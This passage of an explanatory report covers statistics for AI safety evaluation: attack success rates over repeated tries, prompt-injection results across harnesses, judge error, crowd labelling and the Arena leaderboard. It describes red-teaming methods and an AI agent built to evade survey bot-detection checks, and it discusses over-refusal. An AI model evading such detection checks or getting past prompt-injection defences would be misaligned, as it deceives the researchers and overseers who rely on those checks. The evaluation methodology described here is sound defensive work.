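In practice, success rates usually climb more slowly than the formula for independent tries predicts. On the benchmark that The Decoder describes, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every try had the same 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. One likely explanation is that some goals are much harder than others. Attackers achieve the easy ones early, and further tries go into goals they rarely or never achieve.

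Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built this variation into a forecast of the success rate in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that each goal has its own fixed chance of success per try, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. After a large number of tries N, the share of goals for which every try has failed is roughly C × N^(−α), where C is a constant that depends on α and β. When many goals have a chance close to zero, α is small and the success rate rises slowly with more tries.

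The method used 100 tries per goal to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries and was off by about two percentage points on average, while a simpler method was off by 12 points. Fitting the formula to the Opus 4.5 figures for ten and 100 tries gives an α of about 0.25 and a predicted success rate of roughly 79% after 1,000 tries, though two data points are too few to show that the curve fits.

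More tries can also change which attack looks stronger. Feng and colleagues tested two methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that was weaker on a single try had overtaken the other by the 15th. Neither ranking is more correct in general. Someone with automated access to a chatbot can try thousands of times, while someone who plants instructions in an email may get one chance. The number of tries in a test should therefore match the threat model.

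### The system around the model

The same model can also produce very different rates in different products. In a restricted coding environment, a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports research by the security company Lasso, which found that the harness can influence the outcome as much as the model does.

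Developers' own publications are hard to line up for the same reason. A comparison in VentureBeat covers what four of them had released by mid-2026:

| Developer and model | Prompt injection test | Number of tries reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Outside and internal tests in four settings: tool use, coding, computer use and browsing | 1, 10 and 100 on one benchmark; 1 and 200 for coding and computer use |
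| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | An internal test of connections to other services, with known attacks | A single score |
| Google, Gemini 3 series | None published | None |
| Meta, Llama | AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks | No results for repeated tries |

A buyer cannot rank these companies by their published rates. Anthropic's figures for repeated attempts can look worse than a competitor's single score even if Anthropic's model is more resistant. This gives developers a reason to publish less.

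### What zero successes rule out

When no attack succeeds, the uncertainty needs a different calculation. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 independent tries all failing would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. After 300 failures and no success, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. For other numbers of tries with no success, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tries.

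The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, in Anthropic's own testing, no attack on a browser agent running Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 test scenarios. That is a good result for a browser agent, but if each scenario counts as one independent try, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, or about one attack in 43.

The upper limit also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and a better attacker would use different ones. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, discussed 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection. By the approximation above, the true success rate of such attempts should be at most one in 2,000. Willison considered training against such attacks effective, but warned that the failures did not guarantee protection against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

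The tries also have to be independent, and often they aren't. Three hundred rewordings of one idea may all fail for the same reason, so together they may provide little more evidence than a single try.

Developers sometimes report a result of zero in words rather than as a number. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. To turn such a statement into an upper limit on the attack success rate, a reader needs to know how many attempts it is based on. To know what that limit covers, the reader also needs to know who made the attempts and how.

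### Harmless prompts and mistaken judges

Even when two rates refer to the same kind of probability, the prompts or the judge may make them inaccurate. The survey of 17 jailbreaking methods used 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. Without any attack, models complied with 31% to 52% of them, and with 80% or more in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case and clearly would not in two. The other seven were borderline, often because the user only asked whether the model could do something. A high success rate on these requests is therefore poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

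Uneven lists of prompts also undermine comparisons between types of harm. If the prompts about crime are easier to refuse than those about hate speech, a model will seem more vulnerable on hate speech even if it isn't.

Judges add their own errors. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of safe answers. If a model fails 2% of the time, 1,000 answers contain 20 failures and 980 safe answers. The judge flags 18 of the failures and 49 of the safe answers, so the reported rate is 6.7%. If a second model fails 4% of the time, the judge flags 36 of its 40 failures and 48 of its 960 safe answers, for a reported rate of 8.4%. The second model fails twice as often, but its reported rate is only a quarter higher. In both cases most of the flagged answers are safe, and a model that never failed would still have a reported rate of 5%.

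An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the reported rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate from it, then dividing by the difference between the judge's catch rate and its false-alarm rate. For the safer model, this gives 1.7 divided by 85, which is the true rate of 2%.

The correction fails when the judge makes different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each one's answers correctly. The reported failure rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge tends to miss failures in the first system and raise false alarms about the second.

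They also cite real cases from research by Andriushchenko and colleagues. Two kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely for harm, an error they rarely made with other models. In another case, a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Which model appeared safer therefore depended on the judge.

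A model judge may give different verdicts on the same response. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the judge returned ten harmful verdicts in a row. Success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, but the order of the attacks stayed the same. The test sets were small, with as few as ten prompts, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

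The drop disappeared when the researchers turned off the judge's randomness. Turning it off makes a judge more reliable but not more valid. Requiring ten flags in a row is a stricter criterion than requiring one, not just a more accurate version of it, because an answer that the judge flags 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of being flagged ten times in a row. Rates under the two rules therefore aren't comparable.

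Writing separate criteria for each prompt can prevent some of these errors. In *FORTRESS*, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) gave the judge four to seven yes-or-no questions for each of 500 prompts about national security and public safety.

### Scale AI's comparison of six models

A comparison by Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, is a useful test of these conditions. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the company gave six models 1,849 prompts in September 2026. The human-written prompts were single messages covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A model judge counted a response as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on. A model with downloadable weights had the highest violation rate, 44%. All the closed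 frontier models had rates under 16%, and the best two were under 1%.

Conceptual coherence is good as long as the claim stays narrow. The models answered the same single-turn prompts and were judged by the same criterion, so each rate estimates the chance that a model gives usable offensive help in reply to one message of the kind Scale collected. The rates do not estimate how much help a real attacker would get. Oathout and colleagues note that attackers divide a job into pieces that look harmless on their own, which a one-message test cannot capture. They recommend testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, and having experts judge what it builds.

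The ranking might change in longer conversations. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a Cisco study of open-weight models, found that some models were much worse at resisting attacks over several turns than in a single turn, while others did about equally well in both. The gap was largest for models such as Meta's Llama and smaller for Google's Gemma 3 1B.

Comparisons are also biased when testers refine a prompt until it works against one model, because that model will look worse than its competitors on it. Scale AI reported that its testers wrote 91.5% of the prompts for an older leaderboard without targeting a specific model, which keeps this bias small.

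Two models scored under 1%, so the judge cannot have wrongly flagged much more than 1% of their safe answers. It may have made more mistakes on the open-weight model, which gave plain refusals less often. But for that model's true rate to be as low as 16%, the judge would have had to wrongly flag at least a third of its safe answers. Random error is small, at about two percentage points either way on a rate of 44%.

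The results are therefore good evidence that the open-weight model complied with single hostile messages far more often than the closed models did, but they are too weak to rank the best two. A rate under 1% means at most 18 violations, and a difference of a few prompts could come from chance or from the judge.

Scale also has a commercial interest, because it sells red-teaming to frontier laboratories, companies and governments, and benefits when readers conclude that models differ widely and need expert testing. The figures may still be right, but this interest is a reason for someone else to check the prompts and verdicts.

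An attack success rate also leaves out refusals of legitimate requests. A model that refused every request would score a perfect zero but be useless to people who defend networks, whose questions often resemble an attacker's. Oathout and colleagues count such refusals as failures. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, has measured them in 2,390 real interactions from a student cyber defence competition. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards models for both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

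### What a report has to state

The Microsoft group recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring, choose quantities that can be compared, check that the prompts are really harmful, and publish the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method. In practice, a reader who wants to use a success rate needs the report to give:

- the success criteria, worded precisely enough for a second judge to apply them
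- the goals, where they came from, and whether anyone developed the prompts against one of the models being compared
- the system under test, including the model version, the harness, the safeguards and any settings that affect randomness
- the attacker's access, the number of turns and tries per goal, and whether the attacker could adapt between tries
- the unit and the raw counts, for example "12 of 400 goals within ten tries each", with an upper limit if the count is zero
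- who or what judged the responses, and how often that judge missed failures and raised false alarms on each model
- the share of legitimate requests that the same system refused
- who paid for the test, and what the tester sells.

A short label can state how many attempts a success rate covers. Gray Swan labels the results of its tests on chemical and biological misuse "Chance of a break within one attempt", so readers know not to compare them with a rate for 100 attempts. Many academic papers are less clear. Chouldechova and colleagues often found that the definition of the success rate was ambiguous and the published code didn't include the calculation. They had to run new experiments because the existing records were not detailed enough to reanalyse. Evaluators can avoid this problem by keeping the response and verdict for every attempt at each goal, so that others can recalculate the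 rate for a different number of attempts or have a different judge assess the same responses.

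## Crowdsourced labelling: from individual judgments to a label

Measuring an attack success rate requires judging every response, and one person's judgment can be careless, uninformed or unusual. Crowdsourced labelling guards against this by combining several people's judgments of the same response into one label. The combined label improves on a single judgment if the raters pay attention and make different mistakes. Now that chatbots are common, evaluators also have to consider whether raters are using them to do the work.

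### One batch, from recruitment to label

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) describe a batch of labelling from start to finish in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They wanted to know what errors people would find in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, written by four language models and by human writers. They recruited raters through Prolific, which connects researchers with paid participants, and accepted only native English speakers with a 100% approval record on earlier tasks.

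In a study by Hosking and colleagues, one group of raters saw a prompt with two responses and answered ten yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it contradicted itself, went off topic or stated something false. They were told to judge each kind of error separately and to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A different group gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The study kept the groups separate because when the same person did both tasks, the overall scores followed the errors more closely.

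The batch also contained hidden check questions. In some pairs, one of the responses had been written for a different prompt, so an attentive rater should have scored it lower. Raters did so more than 97% of the time. But they also flagged more factual errors and contradictions in the misplaced responses, even though pairing a response with the wrong prompt doesn't make it less true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly form an overall impression and let it influence their answers about specific errors. Passing an attention check therefore doesn't show that a rater can judge one quality at a time.

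Raters judged every output four times, each time beside a response from a different source. To combine these judgments, the researchers averaged the overall scores and took the most common answer to each question about errors. They also collected five extra judgments on each of 200 pairs to measure how well raters agreed.

### Agreement beyond chance

The share of items on which two raters agree is a poor guide when errors are rare, because two people who never flagged anything would agree every time. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure that allows for this, now called Cohen's kappa:

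κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Fleiss's kappa, a related statistic for more than two raters, has the same scale. Anthropic used it on its 2022 red-team data.

If two raters each flag 10% of outputs and agree on 90% of them, kappa is only 0.44. By chance, both would flag an output 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and both would pass it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so p_e is 0.82 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82). Kappa is low because the raters often disagree about which outputs to flag. In 1,000 outputs, each rater flags 100, but only 50 of these are flagged by both. If both had flagged half of all outputs and still agreed on 90%, kappa would be 0.80.

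Other statistics adapt the idea. Krippendorff's alpha, for example, works with missing ratings and ordered scales. Researchers use several of these statistics to check whether a model judge's ratings agree with people's, as Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Metric Match*.

The choice of statistic can make agreement look much better or worse. Hosking and colleagues used Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa and gives higher values when one label dominates. Their AC1 values ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. For the two raters in the worked example, AC1 would be 0.88 where kappa is 0.44, so an AC1 from one project is not comparable with a kappa from another.

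All these statistics measure reliability. Raters who share a misconception can agree perfectly and be wrong.

### Majority votes and shared mistakes

The simplest way to combine labels is a majority vote. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three are right 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% of the time. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, or 94.2% with five such raters.

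Majority voting improves accuracy only to the extent that raters make independent mistakes. If 20% of outputs mislead every rater and the rest mislead none, each rater is right 80% of the time, and so is the majority, however many people vote. If 10% of outputs mislead everyone and raters make independent mistakes on the others, with each rater still right 80% of the time overall, a majority of three is right about 87% of the time. Adding more raters cannot raise that above 90%.

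Majority voting can lower the chance of catching an error that is hard to spot. If each rater notices a certain kind of error 30% of the time, a majority of three notices it only 22% of the time, because at least two of them have to see it.

A majority vote also counts a careful rater and a poor one equally. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that weights raters by their estimated accuracy, without needing to know the correct labels. It works in a loop:

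1. Start with provisional labels, usually the majority votes.
2. Compare each rater with those labels to estimate how often that rater gives each answer when the true label is "harmful", and how often when it is "harmless".
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every output, so that accurate raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

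Suppose the method estimates that one rater is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The first calls an output harmful and the other two call it harmless. If harmful and harmless outputs are equally common, the first rater's answer multiplies the odds of "harmful" by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Each of the other answers divides the odds by 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. The odds are then about 8.4 to 1, an 89% probability that the output is harmful, although the majority called it harmless. If only 10% of outputs are harmful, the probability falls to 48%. The method also estimates this base rate from the data.

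Estimating separate error rates for each true label also helps when raters are strict or lenient. A flag from a rater who flags nearly everything provides little information, but an output they pass is probably harmless.

The Dawid–Skene method assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If most of them miss the same error, the method rates them as accurate and gives less weight to a rater who noticed it. Evaluators can reduce this risk by mixing in outputs that experts have already labelled and comparing each rater's answers with the experts' labels.

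### What attentive raters miss

Hosking and colleagues found a shared blind spot of this kind. In a second experiment, they gave the models hidden instructions to write confidently or hesitantly, and asked crowd raters to look for errors as before. The researchers also checked a sample of the responses. The table shows the share of responses in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

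| Tone of the response | Crowd raters | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

By the crowd's labels, confident text was the most accurate and hesitant text the least, but the researchers' own labels give the opposite order. The researchers admit that they were not strictly unbiased judges. They checked only about 60 responses in each tone, so the differences among their three figures could be partly due to chance, but chance can't explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. The crowd also missed most of the cases in which a confident response misrepresented the material in the prompt (2.6% by the crowd's labels, 19.3% by the researchers').

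These raters had instructions to look facts up, but a fixed fee per pair gives them little reason to take the time. Taking the most common answer probably widened the gap, since an error that only one rater in four notices disappears from the combined label.

Overall scores reflect such errors even less. Refusing to answer lowered a response's score the most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Responses that seemed more assertive also tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). Hosking and colleagues cite a similar result from Kabir and colleagues, who studied ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. People preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

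### Careless raters and sincere disagreement

A majority vote and the Dawid–Skene method assume that every output has one correct label. On questions such as whether a conversation is safe, people may disagree because they hold different views. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) set out to measure this disagreement, whereas most projects try to remove it.

In one study, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Most projects use three to five raters per conversation. The researchers recruited the raters to balance age groups and racial or ethnic groups. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a "yes" to any of them counted as a rating of unsafe.

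Aroyo and colleagues then removed 19 raters, about 15% of the total, for poor work. Some had finished suspiciously fast and others had given every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 still disagreed often. Just over 60% of their ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Agreement also differed between groups, though the pattern depended on the measure. On a standard reliability statistic, Latine raters (those of Latin American origin) agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did. When agreement was measured as the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, white raters agreed the most and multiracial raters the least. These differences make it risky to treat an unusual rating as a mistake, because an evaluator who discards raters for disagreeing with the majority may mostly remove people from a group that is small in the sample.

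A small panel's majority label hides the disagreement. If 40% of the population considers a conversation unsafe, three randomly chosen raters will label it unsafe by majority about 35% of the time. Two such panels would give different labels about 46% of the time, even if every rater were careful. In such cases, reporting the split is more informative, with a breakdown by group if there are enough raters.

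The crowd's majority label also differed from that of Google's trust and safety experts in 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", and in the other 4% it was the reverse. Which label is better depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The experts write the company's rating guidelines, so they are better judges of whether a response breaks its rules, but that doesn't make them better judges of whether users would find it harmful.

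Carelessness leaves signs that don't depend on a rater's opinions, such as answering implausibly fast, giving every item the same answer, or answering the same item differently a few minutes apart. A rater who sincerely disagrees with others should give the same answer when the item is repeated. These signs don't settle every case, since a rater could honestly consider all 350 conversations safe. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to distinguish differences in belief from rater error, poor task design and bad items.

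### Workers who use AI

The signs of carelessness are less useful when a rater gets the answers from a chatbot. The earliest measurements of how often this happens date from 2023. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), then the best-known crowdsourcing platform, to summarize medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to tell human summaries from AI-written ones, and estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In July 2023 they repeated the exercise with 168 workers on Prolific for *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, and estimated that 33% to 35% of the summaries were AI-written. AI saves a lot of effort on summarizing, so these figures are probably higher than for crowd work in general.

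By 2025 the gap between platforms was much wider. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and MTurk in the summer of 2025. They flagged people who admitted using AI, who pasted at least once for every open question, or who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere. This flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. Both figures are imprecise because each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not confirm who had used AI. But *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar share for Prolific. Keystroke records from 928 participants in mid-2025 indicated that about 9% had pasted or otherwise outsourced their answers.

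The later Prolific studies used different tasks and stricter evidence, so the fall from about a third to under a tenth doesn't prove that workers became more honest. Looser evidence gives far higher rates. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. People do that for many reasons, so 45% is an upper limit.

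Common checks caught only some of these workers. Of the people Xu and Malkin flagged, 67% answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the rest, perhaps because they used AI for the written answers and clicked through the other questions. A speed check would have missed most of them, since their median time was about ten minutes and everyone else's was about six. Odd questions distinguished the two groups better. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of the flagged participants described a sphere, while most of the others wrote "round" or "circle".

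Attempts to prevent AI use had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they detected no use, though the drop from 8% amounts to only four people. On MTurk, they disabled copying and pasting, but at least 27.5% of the participants may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation.

Most of this evidence is about written answers. Workers may use chatbots less often for labelling, since a chatbot helps them less when they only have to click "harmful" or "not harmful". They are more tempted to use one when they have to read long responses or justify their choices.

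Raters who consult the same chatbot could damage a combined label more than the same number of raters making independent mistakes, because they will tend to make the same ones. In the drone survey, suspected AI users gave answers that were more alike than everyone else's. Similar answers among raters would raise kappa and lead the Dawid–Skene method to treat those raters as especially accurate. The evaluator would think the labels came from people when many came from a model judge that nobody had chosen or tested.

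### Agents that pass as people

An AI agent can also complete the whole task by itself. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one that gave coherent, plausible survey answers. *Who Answered This Survey?* reports that the agent passed 99.8% of attention checks. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a human.

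Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this shows only what an agent can do once a person gives it a survey link. To earn money on a platform, an agent would also have to hold an account, build up a credible history and avoid checks on its device and behaviour. They distinguish such agents from agents that a person sends to a single survey and from people who use a chatbot for help. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the reputation of such platforms.

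Two large studies from 2026 give different figures for how common AI agents are on real platforms. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first tried 12 detection tests on several AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Some tests were useless because many humans failed them. Five worked well, including an analysis of typing rhythm, a question that only an AI could easily answer, and instructions in transparent text that software reads but people don't see. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of these five.

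The researchers then ran the survey on seven online platforms. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, not statistically different from the in-person rate, and between 8.6% and 19.6% on five others. It was 41% on a CloudResearch service that drew on MTurk. These failures may include people who pasted text or looked up answers, as well as agents.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Its abstract gives agent rates of 11% to 16% on MTurk and 1% or less on every other platform. Even the flagged responses looked more like the work of scripted bots than of language models. Differences in the quality of human respondents across platforms mattered several times more than agents did. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports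 that the tool correctly classified all 125 AI-completed and 124 human-completed test surveys. It also reports Westwood's objection that outsiders cannot check the tool.

That objection is fair, but the studies agree on the main pattern. Zhang and colleagues, who work at universities, also found the worst results by far among MTurk participants and a low rate on Prolific, so the choice of platform matters a great deal. Amazon closed MTurk permanently on 30 September 2026, but its workers' labels remain in older datasets.

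People can also cheat without AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found people buying and selling MTurk worker identities on Facebook. Some apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the payment.

Evaluators can still detect most agents, but only if they keep changing the tests. Zhang and colleagues asked an expert to build an agent with full knowledge of their checks, and the final version escaped detection every time. It cost $6.23 to run per survey, and each survey paid $1. That loss protects low-paid tasks for now, but labelling work that pays specialists much more would offer better returns, and the price of running models is falling quickly.

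### Anthropic's side-by-side tests

Anthropic's main form of human evaluation in 2023 was the side-by-side test, in which crowd workers chose the more helpful or more harmless of two models' responses. The company used these choices to rank its models. It valued the method because a conversation is closer to real use than a multiple-choice exam, and because the test compares models directly.

Anthropic named three limits of the tests. They were slow and expensive because staff had to build web interfaces, write careful instructions and process the data. Workers who tested for harmlessness might see disturbing material. Results also depended on who the raters were.

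The remaining limit was that helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. Anthropic could measure both, but it could not learn from workers' choices how much of one to give up for the other. Which model wins can therefore depend on how the question is worded. When Hosking and colleagues asked raters how happy they would be with a response, refusals lowered the score more than any other fault. Raters who look only for harm, however, may prefer the model that refuses.

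In side-by-side tests, too, workers may prefer one model's answers because they sound more confident. If this produces a wrong ranking, collecting more comparisons would only make that ranking look more certain.

### Questions for crowds and questions for experts

Crowds do best when the answer is visible in the text or when the evaluator wants to measure ordinary people's reactions. They do worse when a correct answer requires research, training or local knowledge. The necessary expertise can come from experience rather than a degree. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Patton and colleagues in which people familiar with gang-related activity labelled data very differently from people who were not.

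| What the evaluator asks | Suitable raters | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Did the response refuse, repeat itself or go off topic? | A general crowd | Inattention |
| Which response do people prefer? | A crowd that resembles the intended users | Confident style wins over accuracy |
| Is the response offensive or unsafe? | A large, varied crowd that includes the people affected | A majority vote hides a minority's view |
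| Does the response break a company's policy? | Staff trained in that policy | Gaps or bias in the policy itself |
| Are the factual claims correct? | People with subject knowledge and time to check | Plausible errors go unnoticed |
| Would specialized instructions work, or cause harm? | Experts in the field | Too few raters to measure disagreement |

Many tasks combine these questions, and an evaluator may not know in advance how much the crowd will miss. The evaluator can estimate this by having experts label a small random sample of the same outputs. The sample has to include outputs the crowd passed as well as those it flagged, because the errors Hosking and colleagues' raters overlooked were in responses they had marked as correct.

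## Public voting sites: from votes to a ranking

Public voting sites also collect crowdsourced labels, but from unpaid visitors who write their own prompts. The best-known site is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in April 2023. It is now a company, and in October 2026 it announced a $200 million investment that valued it at $3.1 billion (Arena, 2026). AI developers pay close attention to its rankings. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) noted that investors were judging billions of dollars of spending by its scores.

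### From a prompt to a vote

A visitor types any prompt, and the site chooses two models to answer it. The answers appear side by side under the names Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models, then votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations cannot influence the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site uses comparisons instead of numerical marks because it is hard to get so many different people to follow one marking scheme.

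Arena discards some votes before it calculates a ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a limit on how many votes the most common prompts can contribute, which removes about 10% of all votes. Another filter removes conversations in which the visitor tried to find out which model was answering. These account for less than 4% of votes. Since September 2025, Arena has also excluded people whose votes look arbitrary.

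### From votes to scores

A model's share of wins is a poor basis for a ranking, because a model that mostly meets weak opponents will win more often. Arena uses a Bradley–Terry score instead, a rating fitted to head-to-head results so that the gap between two models predicts how often one wins. If the two scores are R_A and R_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Predictions depend only on the gap between two models' scores, so adding 100 points to every score would change none of them. The number 400 is a convention from chess ratings. According to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), a model 400 points ahead of another has odds of about 10 to 1 of winning.

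Smaller gaps mean much less than they seem to:

| Gap in points | Expected wins for the higher model | Direct votes needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | about 18,500 |
| 20 | 52.9% | about 1,160 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 190 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 50 |

The last column counts the votes that name a winner between the two models. With n such votes, the standard error of a model's share of them, when near 50%, is 0.5/√n. To rule out an even match with 95% confidence, the observed share has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. With a five-point rating gap, the stronger model's expected share is 0.72 percentage points above 50%, so 0.98/√n has to equal 0.0072, which gives about 18,500 votes. With that many votes, the test would still miss a real five-point gap half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 38,000 votes.

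A program starts with provisional scores, uses the formula to calculate how probable each recorded vote was, and adjusts the scores until the whole set of votes is as probable as possible. This fit also uses indirect evidence. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, each result implies a gap of 100 points, so A should be 200 points ahead of C and beat it about 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two directly.

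Arena first used Elo, the rating system from chess, and changed to Bradley–Terry in December 2023. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes research that found Bradley–Terry accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. Otherwise, it could make a new model look stronger than it was. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results in that research. In July 2025, Arena began giving less weight to battles that occur often. This makes the scores fairer to new and retired models but also less certain, so more models end up tied.

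### From scores to ranks

Arena lists a model once its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes. If every voter picks a winner and the opponents are about as strong as the model, the 95% confidence interval after 1,000 votes extends about 22 points on either side of the score. With 10,000 votes, it extends about seven points on either side.

To show this uncertainty, Arena publishes a rank spread beside each model's rank. The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above its lower limit. Suppose three models score 1510, 1503 and 1490, each plus or minus six points. The first two intervals overlap, so both models have a spread of 1 to 2 and count as tied, and the votes don't support calling the first model the winner. The third model's interval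 ends at 1496, just below the second's lower limit of 1497, so its rank is 3 with no spread.

Arena has also released the code that calculates its rankings and publishes some of its vote data, which outsiders have used to check the method.

### How votes compared with experts' judgments

The main check on the votes dates from the site's first year. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. Chiang and colleagues took a random sample of battles between GPT-4 Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. They asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge the same answers without seeing the models' names. These experts looked up facts and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

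The crowd agreed with individual experts in 72.8% to 83.1% of cases. Two experts agreed with each other in 89.8% of the Llama 2 battles and 79.4% of the GPT-3.5 battles. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference between crowd and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Crowd workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues also overlooked factual errors.

These percentages don't account for agreement by chance. GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of the Llama 2 battles by the crowd's votes and 87% to 89% by the experts'. If nobody had called a tie, two people who picked it at those rates without reading the answers would have agreed 73% to 75% of the time. The crowd agreed with the experts on 72.8% and 77.8% of those battles, which is weak evidence that individual votes were accurate. The evidence from the GPT-3.5 battles is stronger, with agreement of 73.8% and 83.1%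 where chance would give 67% and 71%.

A ranking can be correct despite many careless votes, because errors that favour neither model cancel out. The crowd and the experts agreed on which model was stronger. But careless votes push win rates towards 50%, which makes the gaps between models look smaller than they are. By the formula, the crowd's win rate of 81% corresponds to a gap of about 255 points, while the experts' win rates correspond to gaps of 330 to 370.

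The voters may also not be typical users. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers, and warned that prompts typed into a chat page might not resemble professional use. Results can depend heavily on the prompts. When a model judge compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on small sets of visitors' prompts, GPT-4 won about 97% of the time on programming games in Python but 53% on recommending films. A single overall score averages these differences, giving more weight to the kinds of prompts visitors submit most often.

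### What a single score leaves out

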